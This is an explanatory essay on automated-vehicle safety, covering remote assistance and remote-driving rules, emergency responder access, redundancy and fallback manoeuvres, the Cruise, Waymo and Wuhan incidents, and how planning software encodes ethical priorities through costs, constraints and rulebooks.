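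Markey treats the rate of remote assistance as a measure of how autonomous the cars are. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, instead asks in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. His is the better question, since a car could ask for help every day and be very safe, or ask once a year and get a disastrous answer. But it would be hard to judge the combination without knowing how often the assistant helps. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation.

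### Germany's rules for remote drivers

Germany regulates remote driving as a form of driving. Since 1 December 2025, the transport ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025) has allowed people to steer vehicles on public roads from a control station, but only in approved areas and at no more than 80 km/h. The regulation expires in November 2030. *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* (heise online) reports an early use in Berlin, where a car-sharing service will be able to deliver rental cars to customers' doors this way.

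The remote driver is the legal driver while she controls the car or is supposed to. She must be in Germany, work for the vehicle's keeper, be at least 21 and have held the right licence for three years. Before each session she logs in and confirms that she is ready, and equipment at her station must establish that she is fit to drive. The English text of an earlier draft, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), also forbade her to drive more than one vehicle at a time.

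People on board must see and hear a signal when remote driving begins. If the vehicle has a driver's seat from which someone may take over, using the wheel or pedals there must switch off remote driving. The person in that seat can therefore override the remote driver, which is reasonable because the person in the vehicle has no transmission delay and would be in any crash.

The regulation also turns delay into a speed limit. It adds the time from the camera to the remote driver's screen to the time from her controls to the car's steering and brakes, and allows 0.2 seconds in total. If the delay is longer, she has to slow down until the car travels no further during it than it would have travelled in 0.2 seconds at the original speed:

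new speed = old speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car at 80 km/h has to slow to 64 km/h. If the delay persists, the system recalculates from the lower speed, which gives 51 km/h and then 41 km/h. The rule would not apply to Waymo's overseas agents, because they do not drive. But if their signals take 0.25 seconds in each direction, a remote driver with the same connection would have to slow from 50 km/h to 20 km/h at the first calculation.

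Some of a driver's duties are hard to perform remotely. Bird & Bird ask how a remote driver is supposed to put out a warning triangle after a breakdown or wait at the scene of an accident.

### How police and firefighters reach the car

Emergency crews can try to direct an automated car with the signals they use for other drivers, such as flashing lights, flares, cones and hand gestures. They can also ask the company's staff to move or stop the car. If it has a steering wheel and the company has released the controls, a crew member can drive it away. Otherwise, they can tow it.

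Signals are the fastest of these methods because nobody has to make a phone call, but they work only if the ADS recognises them. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the letter described vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" without naming any companies, and announced meetings with developers by the end of the month.

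Remote assistance is badly suited to catching such failures. Waymo's agents respond to requests from the car and do not watch it. If the ADS has not recognised that the car is entering a fire scene, it may not send a request, and the agents will not know anything is wrong until someone at the scene calls. After a shooting in Austin in March 2026, Axios concluded that remote supervision has limits when vehicles or the public need urgent intervention.

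Texas has had several such incidents. In late May 2026, local media reported that a Waymo car in Dallas had partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to an apartment fire. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that, the same spring, one Waymo car tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and another drove into floodwater. The state's new rules require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and strengthen oversight of their fleets. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the rules directly to robotaxis that blocked first responders.

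California's rules give emergency crews more direct powers. Companies that run driverless cars there already had to give the police and fire services a plan explaining how to contact remote staff, get the car off the road and tell whether it is driving itself. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, added duties from July 2026. Each car must have a two-way voice link so that an officer beside it can talk to a remote operator, and the company must keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Officials can also send the company a geofencing message that marks an area on the map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area.

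A geofencing message can keep dozens of cars away from a wildfire without anyone stopping each one. It helps less when a crew is already on the way, because a fire engine at 50 km/h covers almost 1.7 kilometres in two minutes. For a single car in a narrow street, talking to an operator through the car's voice link is probably quicker, and driving the car away may be quicker still.

Emergency crews cannot drive Tesla's Cybercab manually because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Austin's crews trained to handle the vehicles in September 2026, before a spell of severe weather (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*). If a street is flooding and the remote connection is poor, crews may have to tow or push a Cybercab, whereas they could drive a car with manual controls to higher ground.

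### Who could misuse each channel

Anyone in the cabin can press a passenger's stop button, including a bored child or a drunk friend of the person who booked the ride. Companies can accept this because a false pull-over request does little more than delay the trip. The designer of an emergency-stop switch has to weigh the occasional prank against the rider who has seen something the sensors missed.

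Remote staff can affect far more cars, so companies check them more carefully. Tesla's operators need a physical security device as well as their login details to connect to a car. They cannot choose the car, because internal software assigns each session, and the company logs what they do. May Mobility's system rejects commands that are unauthorised or out of date, which guards against both intruders and network delays. Aurora goes further by leaving out remote control of steering, braking and acceleration, so an intruder could not use it to take over a vehicle, but might still be able to send bad advice.

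An honest agent who is tired or doesn't know the local rules may be a more common problem than an intruder. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented risk. But an American licence would be weak protection, because someone who passed the test in Michigan may never have learned the rules of a Texas school zone. A test on the rules of the cities where the agent assists cars would be more relevant. According to Nuro's letter, California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the company's remote assistants based in the state and adds them to its permits.

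Emergency signals are the hardest to verify. A car's cameras can detect a reflective jacket and a raised hand, but anyone can buy a reflective jacket. Remote staff have a similar problem when a caller claims to be a police officer, and a real officer at a fire has no time for a long identity check. It makes sense to ask for less proof when a mistake would do less harm. If a caller wants one car to wait at the kerb for a minute, the operator can agree and check afterwards. If a caller wants the doors unlocked with a frightened passenger inside, the operator should ring the police dispatcher first, unless the cameras show that the car is on fire.

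## How the vehicle makes itself safe when something fails

A lift is an example of a fail-safe machine. Springs push its brakes on and electric power holds them off, so the lift stops safely if the power fails. A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault, perhaps less well than before. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

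A self-driving car can stop, so in principle it can be fail-safe like the lift, but it first has to be fail-operational for a short time. At speed, it needs several seconds of braking and steering to reach a standstill. If a fault shut everything down at once, the car would roll on uncontrolled.

### Seven seconds of driving

Suppose a car on a motorway detects a serious fault at 100 km/h, or 27.78 metres a second, and brakes at a steady 4 metres per second squared (m/s²):

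time to stop = 27.78 ÷ 4 = about 7 seconds

distance = 27.78² ÷ (2 × 4) = about 96 metres

Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² during a fallback. The drafting papers for the new UN rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also use this figure as a threshold. It is roughly half of what good brakes can achieve on a dry road.

A harder stop would be shorter but more dangerous for the traffic behind. Suppose a driver follows two seconds behind the car at the same speed and needs three seconds to react. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², she can still stop in time by braking at about 5.6 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 48 metres and she will almost certainly hit it.

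The car also has to steer during those seven seconds. On a gentle motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car that braked perfectly but went straight on would end up about 4.7 metres off course, more than the width of a lane.

### Two of everything

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the brake booster fails, she can press the pedal harder, and if the power steering fails, she can still turn the wheel with some effort. An ADS with nobody ready at the controls needs a second machine as its backup.

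A car can have two electronic units that each build pressure in the brake lines, so one can stop the car if the other fails. The electric parking brake is a weaker last resort. A steering motor can have two sets of windings, each with its own electronics, so losing one leaves about half the force. That is usually enough at motorway speed, when steering takes less force. If the steering fails completely, braking harder on one side will still turn the car, though crudely.

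All these units need electricity, so the car also needs two power supplies and a switch that separates them very quickly. Otherwise a short circuit in one could drain both. Two computers usually monitor each other by exchanging a regular signal. If the main computer's signal stops, the second takes over and follows a stopping path that the main computer calculated moments earlier. Waymo's safety report describes a secondary computer that is always running and can bring the car to a safe stop.

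Duplicating a part helps greatly if the two copies fail independently. Suppose a braking unit fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that two independent units both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. But if just 1% of failures have a cause that disables both units, such as a flood or a shared manufacturing defect, the chance is about one in ten million, a thousand times higher. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and adding a third or fourth identical unit does little to prevent them.

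A car shouldn't simply carry on after switching to its spare unit, because the risk of a second failure grows with driving time. By the same figures, the chance that the second unit also fails is about one in six million over the next minute and one in 100,000 over a further hour. Relying on the spare may be acceptable for getting off a motorway, but not for finishing a long trip.

Software is especially prone to common-cause failure, because two computers running the same program will produce the same error, and comparing their outputs will not reveal it. One remedy is diversity, in which the backup uses different hardware or code. Under the parallel UN Global Technical Regulation, manufacturers should describe how their system responds to failures. A June 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists fallback, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of automated functions as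 possible responses.

### A simple checker for a complex planner

A computer can also produce a bad plan even when every part of it is working. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, may contain millions of learned parameters, and nobody can test it in every situation. Many engineers therefore pair it with a much simpler program that checks each plan before the car follows it. They call this a doer/checker architecture. If a plan fails the check, the checker replaces it with a safer one, usually a stop.

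The design works because checking a path is easier than finding a good one. A checker has to test whether the path stays on the road and leaves enough room to stop, but it doesn't have to evaluate whether overtaking a van would be a good move.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the checker assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s². The car then needs about 20 metres to stop. There is an obstacle 25 metres ahead, and the planner proposes to hold the car's speed for another half-second. The car could stop in time now, but after that half-second only 18 metres would remain. The checker has to reject the plan immediately, because the emergency stop it would substitute would no longer work half a second later. A good checker therefore tests whether the next step is safe and whether a safe stop will still be possible after it.

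The checker's weak point is its obstacle data. If it uses the same cameras and recognition software as the planner, and that software misses a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. Giving the checker its own sensors helps but costs more, and the two sets of sensors will sometimes give conflicting readings. The architecture treats a stop as the safe response, but a checker that stops the car at every conflict will strand it in traffic because of plastic bags and puddles.

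### What counts as a safe stop

SAE's taxonomy defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or an automated driving system may bring the vehicle to, to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, notes that SAE added the word "stopped" in the 2021 edition, and that the definition covers stopping in the car's own lane as well as on the shoulder.

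The British vocabulary changed in a similar way. In January 2020, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, the definition had become a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The newer wording is easier to test, because anyone can see whether a car has stopped, but it sets a lower standard. A car that stops in the fast lane when the hard shoulder is empty has still reduced the risk compared with rolling on blindly.

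A post by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes two meanings of the SAE term "minimal risk condition". The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given the limits of its automated driving system (ADS), the rest of the vehicle and the road. The expected condition takes only the vehicle and the road into account. If an ADS cannot change lanes during a fallback, stopping in lane is always its attainable condition. But if the steering works and there is a free shoulder alongside, people would reasonably expect the car to pull over. The expected condition is the better standard for judging a design, because under the attainable one, a manufacturer can lower the requirement by building a less capable system.

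At Level 3, SAE leaves the fallback to the person who takes over, but the system may be able to reach this condition by itself in some circumstances, for instance when there is a clear shoulder next to the car. A Level 4 system must be able to do so everywhere in its operational design domain. Both require a working ADS. If the ADS has broken down, the vehicle needs what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, a more basic function outside the ADS that brings the car to a standstill. Karakaya explains that this is for rare, catastrophic events.

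UN Regulation No. 185 uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late change to the draft replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is weaker but probably more accurate, since no car can know that it has found the least risky place to stop.

The regulation sets out when an ADS must reach a mitigated risk condition, but the manufacturer decides how. Under a proposal for the UNECE guidance document, the car would end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop, for example, in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking spot.

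The new UN rules also distinguish between systems that rely on a person to take over and those that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security company's summary of the parallel Global Technical Regulation, says that a system that relies on a person must go to a mitigated risk condition by itself if that person is missing or does not respond to a takeover request. Draft guidance had suggested that the two kinds could stop to different standards. SAE objected. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) lists its proposal, which would have both kinds aim for a safe place and obey the traffic rules when they leave their operational design domain. The expert group has put off explaining the differences more fully until the next phase of its work.

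### How the car chooses where to stop

The possible fallbacks form a ladder. Each step down requires less of the car and usually leaves it in a worse place.

| Fallback | What must still work | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on slowly to an exit or a parking spot | Almost everything, for several minutes | Everyone the car passes on the way |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | Brakes, steering and a view of the lanes to be crossed | Traffic in those lanes, then anyone on the shoulder |
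| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to follow the lane | Passengers and the people coming up behind |
| Stop straight ahead | Brakes | The same people, plus anyone beside the road if it bends |

The international standard for these manoeuvres (ISO, 2024) divides them into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. It also covers when a car may switch from one type to another partway through, for instance if the shoulder turns out to be blocked. It gives principles for choosing between them based on the state of the vehicle and the traffic, but does not prescribe an algorithm. Karakaya reports that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute recommends whichever manoeuvre has the lower risk.

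To compare two stopping places, the software has to add the risk of driving to each one to the risk of standing there. Suppose a car with a damaged sensor is doing 60 km/h, and the hard shoulder begins 400 metres ahead, or 24 seconds away. Stopping in lane would take about four seconds. Assume the chance of another vehicle hitting the stopped car before help arrives is 1 in 1,000 in the lane and 1 in 10,000 on the shoulder.

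If the damage adds a collision risk of one in 100,000 for every second of driving, driving to the shoulder leads to 34 collisions in 100,000 such cases and stopping in the lane leads to 104, so the car should drive on to the shoulder. If the damage adds ten times that risk, the figures are 250 for the shoulder and 140 for the lane, so the car should stop in the lane.

I invented these numbers. The right ones would be hard to determine in a real car, because a faulty sensor gives unreliable information about the extent of its own fault.

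Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by deciding in advance which fallback goes with which fault. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) does this for cars that park themselves, which is a simple setting. A car that recognises damage or misuse must go directly to a minimal risk condition. If it only appears to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error, it may carry on once it has confirmed where it is. These cars drive at no more than 30 km/h, and stopping from that speed at 4 m/s² takes about two seconds and nine metres. A direct stop is much easier to justify in a car park than on a ring road.

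People in the car may also disagree with its choice. Karakaya ran four studies, including a video survey of drivers and a study of how well surrounding traffic could cope with fallback manoeuvres. Drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre to the one the car performed, and this mismatch was the main reason they intervened. Intervening during a fallback manoeuvre can be dangerous if the driver has not checked the next lane. Karakaya found that the car could, in some circumstances, reduce the risk of a collision by telling the driver about traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

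### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car had travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) during the pull-over and reached 7 mph (11 km/h). The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The woman survived with serious injuries. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and that the car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after similar crashes.

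The brakes, steering and computers were all working, and the car carried out the fallback it had selected. The additional harm came from moving up the ladder of fallbacks, from the lane to the kerb. In terms of the arithmetic above, the software counted the risk of standing in the road but gave no weight to the possibility that a person was under the car. A separate checker would have caught this only if it had data showing she was there.

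A draft of the Global Technical Regulation, quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), has the ADS "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. Such an agent is a police officer or someone with similar authority. The Alliance, which represents carmakers in the US, objects that the rule seems to assume an agent will be nearby, although emergency response times vary widely across the country.

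That objection has some force on a rural motorway, where a car with a dented wing might block a live lane for half an hour. On a city street, the rule looks right because it does not depend on the car correctly identifying what it hit, which the Cruise car failed to do. A possible compromise is to let the car move once a person has checked underneath and around it, though a remote assistant could do this only if the cameras covered the underside.

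Regulators also need to know when a fallback goes wrong. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had sent NHTSA a false report that left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### When whole fleets stop

One car stopped in its lane is a nuisance that other drivers can usually get around, but when a hundred cars stop at the same time, they block each other and the people coming to move them.

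On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions. An industry source quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) says the dead lights triggered a minimal-risk strategy. Waymo instead attributed the stalls to a backlog of requests to its remote staff. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and too many arrived at once. Waymo later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

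Asking a remote agent for confirmation is a sensible precaution when one car is confused, but it becomes a common-cause failure in a power cut, when every car has the same question. If all of Waymo's 70 or so remote agents on duty helped one city and each answer took 30 seconds, they could give about 140 answers a minute. Suppose 500 cars ask at every dark junction and drive for two minutes between junctions. Each car could then get an answer only once every 3.6 minutes, so it would stand at each junction for about a minute and a half.

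A worse stoppage happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, puts the number at 80 to 100, some of them on the second and third ring roads, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives at least 100. Police reported no injuries, but according to 凤凰网, several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars.

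Passengers' experiences varied widely. According to FintecDaily, one told reporters that he saw an on-screen message asking him to stay in the car with his belt on and saying that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, he pressed the SOS button, reached an operator within seconds and got out through a door that opened normally. Another passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours until traffic police arrived. In *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, Spooky (2026) reports that some people could not open the doors and others were too scared to get out into heavy traffic.

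凤凰网 attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. The police gave only a preliminary finding of a system fault, and Baidu had still not published the cause by early September. If 凤凰网 is right, the design is hard to defend, because losing a network link does not damage a car's brakes, steering or cameras. The cars should have been able to leave the ring road and park.

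There is a case for making a disconnected car park at the next suitable place instead of finishing its trip, because it can't get remote assistance if it meets a situation it can't handle, and its passengers may be unable to reach anyone. These reasons don't justify stopping on an elevated road, where passengers may still be unable to reach anyone. Having two brake circuits and two computers in each car doesn't help if the whole fleet depends on one server and every car stops immediately when it loses the connection.

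Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months. It resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In August, Apollo Go cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan, away from the crowded centre. According to FintecDaily, Baidu has not disclosed what it changed in the software, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars now handle a lost connection better or only drive where a stoppage would matter less.

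The clearest response was a mandatory Chinese safety standard for automated driving, which standard-setters finished drafting in June. According to 凤凰网, when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the ADS must work out a reasonable response using its onboard systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff. This requirement directly addresses the reported cause, and it would also have helped in San Francisco if a "reasonable" response has to involve more than waiting at the junction.

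The UN rules may be less thorough. Manufacturers will have to report cases in which an ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that this provision requires no report when a car reaches one in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other traffic occur during the manoeuvre. The regulation also does not define an unsafe stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A collision may have to be reported under another heading, but a car that stops on an elevated road with a passenger afraid to open the door could still count as having reached a mitigated risk condition.

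### Who bears the risk of a stop

Deciding where to stop involves an ethical choice, even if engineers treat it as a technical matter of estimating the risks, adding them up and taking the smallest total. This is often the right method, but it counts a passenger's injury the same as a stranger's, even though the passenger chose to get into the car and the motorcyclist behind it made no such choice. Many people would accept equal weights, while others would give strangers more protection because the fault is in somebody else's car.

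Someone also has to decide what counts as a loss. SAE's definition mentions only the risk of a crash, so it doesn't cover a car that blocks a fire engine in an empty street. The European definition in FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) refers to "a collision or other loss", which could include passengers being trapped on an elevated road for two hours or an ambulance being delayed behind the car.

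If a robotaxi's forward sensors fail on a city street with a kerbside cycle lane, it can stop where it is or pull in to the kerb. Stopping exposes its passengers to a small risk of a rear-end collision, but a steel body and airbags protect them. Pulling in lets them get out easily and keeps traffic flowing, but the car has to cross the cycle lane with damaged sensors and then block it, which forces cyclists out among the cars. Pulling in may even result in fewer expected collisions, since minor rear-end bumps are common, but it shifts the danger from the passengers to cyclists, who have no such protection. Stopping in the traffic lane is therefore probably the better choice, although the passengers and most of the drivers behind would prefer the kerb.

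## How ethical rules and learned preferences are built into driving software

A car with damaged sensors will keep out of a cycle lane only if its engineers programmed that priority or its software learned it from examples. Engineers can build in such a priority in three main ways. A hard constraint forbids certain movements, whatever the benefit. A weighted penalty discourages a movement but allows it if the benefit is large enough. Training on driving data can also give the software a preference that nobody wrote down. If a passenger asks for something that conflicts with the priority, the car's response will differ greatly depending on which method was used.

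### Costs and constraints

Planning software compares many possible paths for the next few seconds, gives each a score and follows the one with the lowest. Gerdes and Thornton start with a path-following problem that has no ethics in it:

J = C₁ × Σ e(i)² + C₂ × Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

J is the total penalty for a path. The first sum adds up the squares of e, the car's distance from its intended line at successive moments, and the second adds up the changes in the steering angle δ. The engineer chooses the weights C₁ and C₂. A larger C₁ keeps the car close to the line with sharper steering, while a larger C₂ makes it steer gently and drift slightly from the line.

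Designers can add an ethical aim as another term in the sum. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians, and a taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort. They compare this method to consequentialism, the view that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right.

Costs work less well for things that should almost never happen. An engineer could make hitting a pedestrian a million times as costly as a jerk of the steering, but numbers of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic. Using a cost also implies that enough smooth steering could make up for hitting a pedestrian, which nobody believes. Gerdes and Thornton propose making collision avoidance a constraint instead, and they compare constraints to deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the outcome.

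Constraints can conflict. If a child runs into the road and the only free space is across a double line, no path satisfies both the rule about children and the rule about lines. Engineers handle this with slack variables, which let the software violate constraints only when no path satisfies them all. The software assigns each violation a very high penalty, and a higher one for the child than for the line, so the car crosses the line.

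Gerdes and Thornton would treat most traffic laws as costs from the start, because human drivers already weigh them against safety and the flow of traffic. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* is stricter, allowing a car to break the law only when necessary to avoid a collision. A car could cross a double line to avoid hitting a cyclist, but not to save time. The article adds that not everyone in the industry agrees, and that some people prefer "naturalistic" driving, in which the car speeds when the human drivers around it do.

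Google's early cars sometimes exceeded the speed limit, and Gerdes and Thornton explained this differently in the two editions of their chapter. In the 2015 edition, they wrote that the cars were programmed to do so when the operator commanded it. In the 2016 edition, they wrote that the cars were programmed to do so when speeding increased safety. A person's order to relax the rule therefore matters only in the 2015 version.

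### A lorry beside a solid line

Suppose a lorry is unloading in the car's lane, next to a solid line that the car may not normally cross. The engineers have set a penalty of 50 for crossing the line, 1 for each second of delay and 10,000 for a collision. The oncoming lane looks clear, and the software estimates the probability of a collision while passing at 0.001.

cost of crossing = 50 + (0.001 × 10,000) = 60

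cost of waiting = 1 × expected wait in seconds

The car crosses over to pass a stopped lorry once it predicts a wait of more than 60 seconds. It stays put if the lorry's driver is closing the rear doors, but goes round if he is carrying out a sofa. Only the remaining wait counts, so a car that keeps predicting another 40 seconds could wait indefinitely. To prevent this, its engineers would have to make the predicted wait grow the longer the lorry stays still.

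If the software treats the centre line as a hard constraint, the car never crosses it, even to pass a lorry blocking its lane. Slack variables, which allow constraints to be violated, don't help because they take effect only when no path satisfies every constraint, and stopping behind the lorry satisfies them all. Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car got stuck in the same way. When they lowered the penalty for crossing, it passed on the left, and it could use the shoulder where the oncoming lane was too dangerous. The Stanford thesis *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* repeated the comparison with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

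A hard constraint may be stricter than the law it represents. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and safe. If engineers encode the rule without this exception, the car will not cross the line even when the law allows it.

The passenger now presses "go" when the car expects to wait another 30 seconds. The formula has no term for her request, so the engineers have to decide what the button changes. The table gives the shortest expected wait at which the car would cross on the clear road and at a blind bend where the probability of a collision is 0.05.

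| Effect of pressing "go" | Clear road | Blind bend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 550 s |
| Each second of delay costs 3 instead of 1 | 20 s | 183 s |
| Crossing the line costs nothing | 10 s | 500 s |
| Crossing earns a bonus of 1,000 | At once | At once |
| None, and the line is a hard constraint | Never | Never |

On the clear road, increasing the penalty for delay or removing the penalty for crossing the line would get the passenger moving immediately. Both seem reasonable ways to account for her hurry, provided the law permits the crossing, because she is only expressing how much she values her time, without making any claim about oncoming traffic. The bonus is a bad design because it is large enough to outweigh the collision penalty, so she could send the car round a blind bend with a one in 20 chance of a crash.

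But the blind-bend column is alarming even without the bonus, because with no button pressed the car still takes that same one in 20 chance if it expects to wait more than about nine minutes. When risk and delay are measured on the same scale, a long enough delay can outweigh any risk. The values used here also treat a collision as only as bad as 10,000 seconds of waiting, or 2 hours and 47 minutes, which might be reasonable for a scraped door but hardly for a death. Raising the collision cost to ten million would fix this case, but then even the clear road would have an expected collision cost of 10,000, and the car would be nearly as stuck as one with a hard constraint.

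### Ranking the rules

Engineers can rank the rules by priority instead of giving every consideration a numerical weight. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company then owned by the supplier Aptiv.

A rule in this approach is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. The score should reflect how badly the car breaks the rule, because some violations may be unavoidable. A speed rule can count the seconds spent above 45 km/h instead of just recording a breach. A rule about hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will still brake.

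A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranking rule that it breaks less badly. A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. For example, a car may be able to squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or cross the line and leave a wider gap. Either is acceptable if the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, but the car crosses the line if clearance ranks higher.

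Censi and colleagues also rank collisions by fault. A car that can't stop for an obstacle may be able to swerve, but only into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook gives higher priority to avoiding collisions the car would cause than to avoiding those others would cause, so the car hits the obstacle. That is probably the better choice here, though fault is a poor guide to harm. The same ranking could make a car accept a severe crash that was somebody else's fault to avoid causing a minor one.

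A strict ranking gives strange results in the lorry example. If staying behind the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits indefinitely. With the order reversed, it crosses the line to save one second. To restore the 60-second threshold, the engineer has to write a delay rule that counts only the time after the first minute. The collision rule also has to exclude risks below some level, because otherwise a one-in-1,000 chance of a crash would outrank any amount of waiting. Priorities are much easier to read in a ranking than in a list of weights, but the ranking still depends on numbers inside the rules.

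A rulebook also shows how much authority a passenger's "go" command has. Censi and colleagues show that engineers can safely add a rule to an existing book only at the bottom, since anywhere else it may overturn earlier preferences. At the bottom, "go" would only decide between outcomes that every other rule scores equally, so it would almost never move the car. To be useful, it has to rank above the rule against crossing a solid line and below the rule against collisions. The passenger could then waive a traffic rule whenever the road was clear, which is more than a taxi passenger can demand of a human driver. It would be better to write the law's exceptions into the solid-line rule and let "go" operate within them.

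### Sharing out the risk

Collisions are rare, but almost every manoeuvre shifts some risk from one person to another. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room brings its passengers closer to oncoming traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner that calculates these shifts and is designed to make them fair. They described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

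The planner generates many candidate paths. For each path and each road user, it estimates the probability p of a collision and the harm H the collision would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk to that road user is the highest value of p × H at any moment along the path. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner calculates p from the spread of these predictions.

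Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A struck by B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, the change is:

Δv = m(B) ÷ (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 18 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 100 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by 2. A second formula, fitted to American crash records, converts the change into the probability of a serious injury:

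H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c(area)))

The constants differ for people inside vehicles and people without protection, and c(area) depends on where the impact occurs. The model deliberately leaves out age, sex and quality of life, and it also ignores damage to property.

The planner then scores the distribution of risk:

J(risk) = w(B) × J(B) + w(E) × J(E) + w(M) × J(M) − w(B) × J(R)

J(B) is the average risk to everyone involved, and J(E) is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. J(M) is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power that reduces its influence. J(R) discounts the risk to people responsible for the danger, such as a driver who has jumped a red light. The w terms are weights.

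The equality term can change the decision. Suppose that on a path close to a cyclist, the risk is 1 in 100,000 for the passenger and 5 in 100,000 for the cyclist, while on a wider path the figures are 3 and 4. The close path has the lower average risk, 3 against 3.5, but the difference between the two people's risks is 4 on the close path and 1 on the wide one. With equal weights on these two terms, the scores are 7 and 4.5, so the car takes the wide path, accepting slightly more total risk to divide it more evenly.

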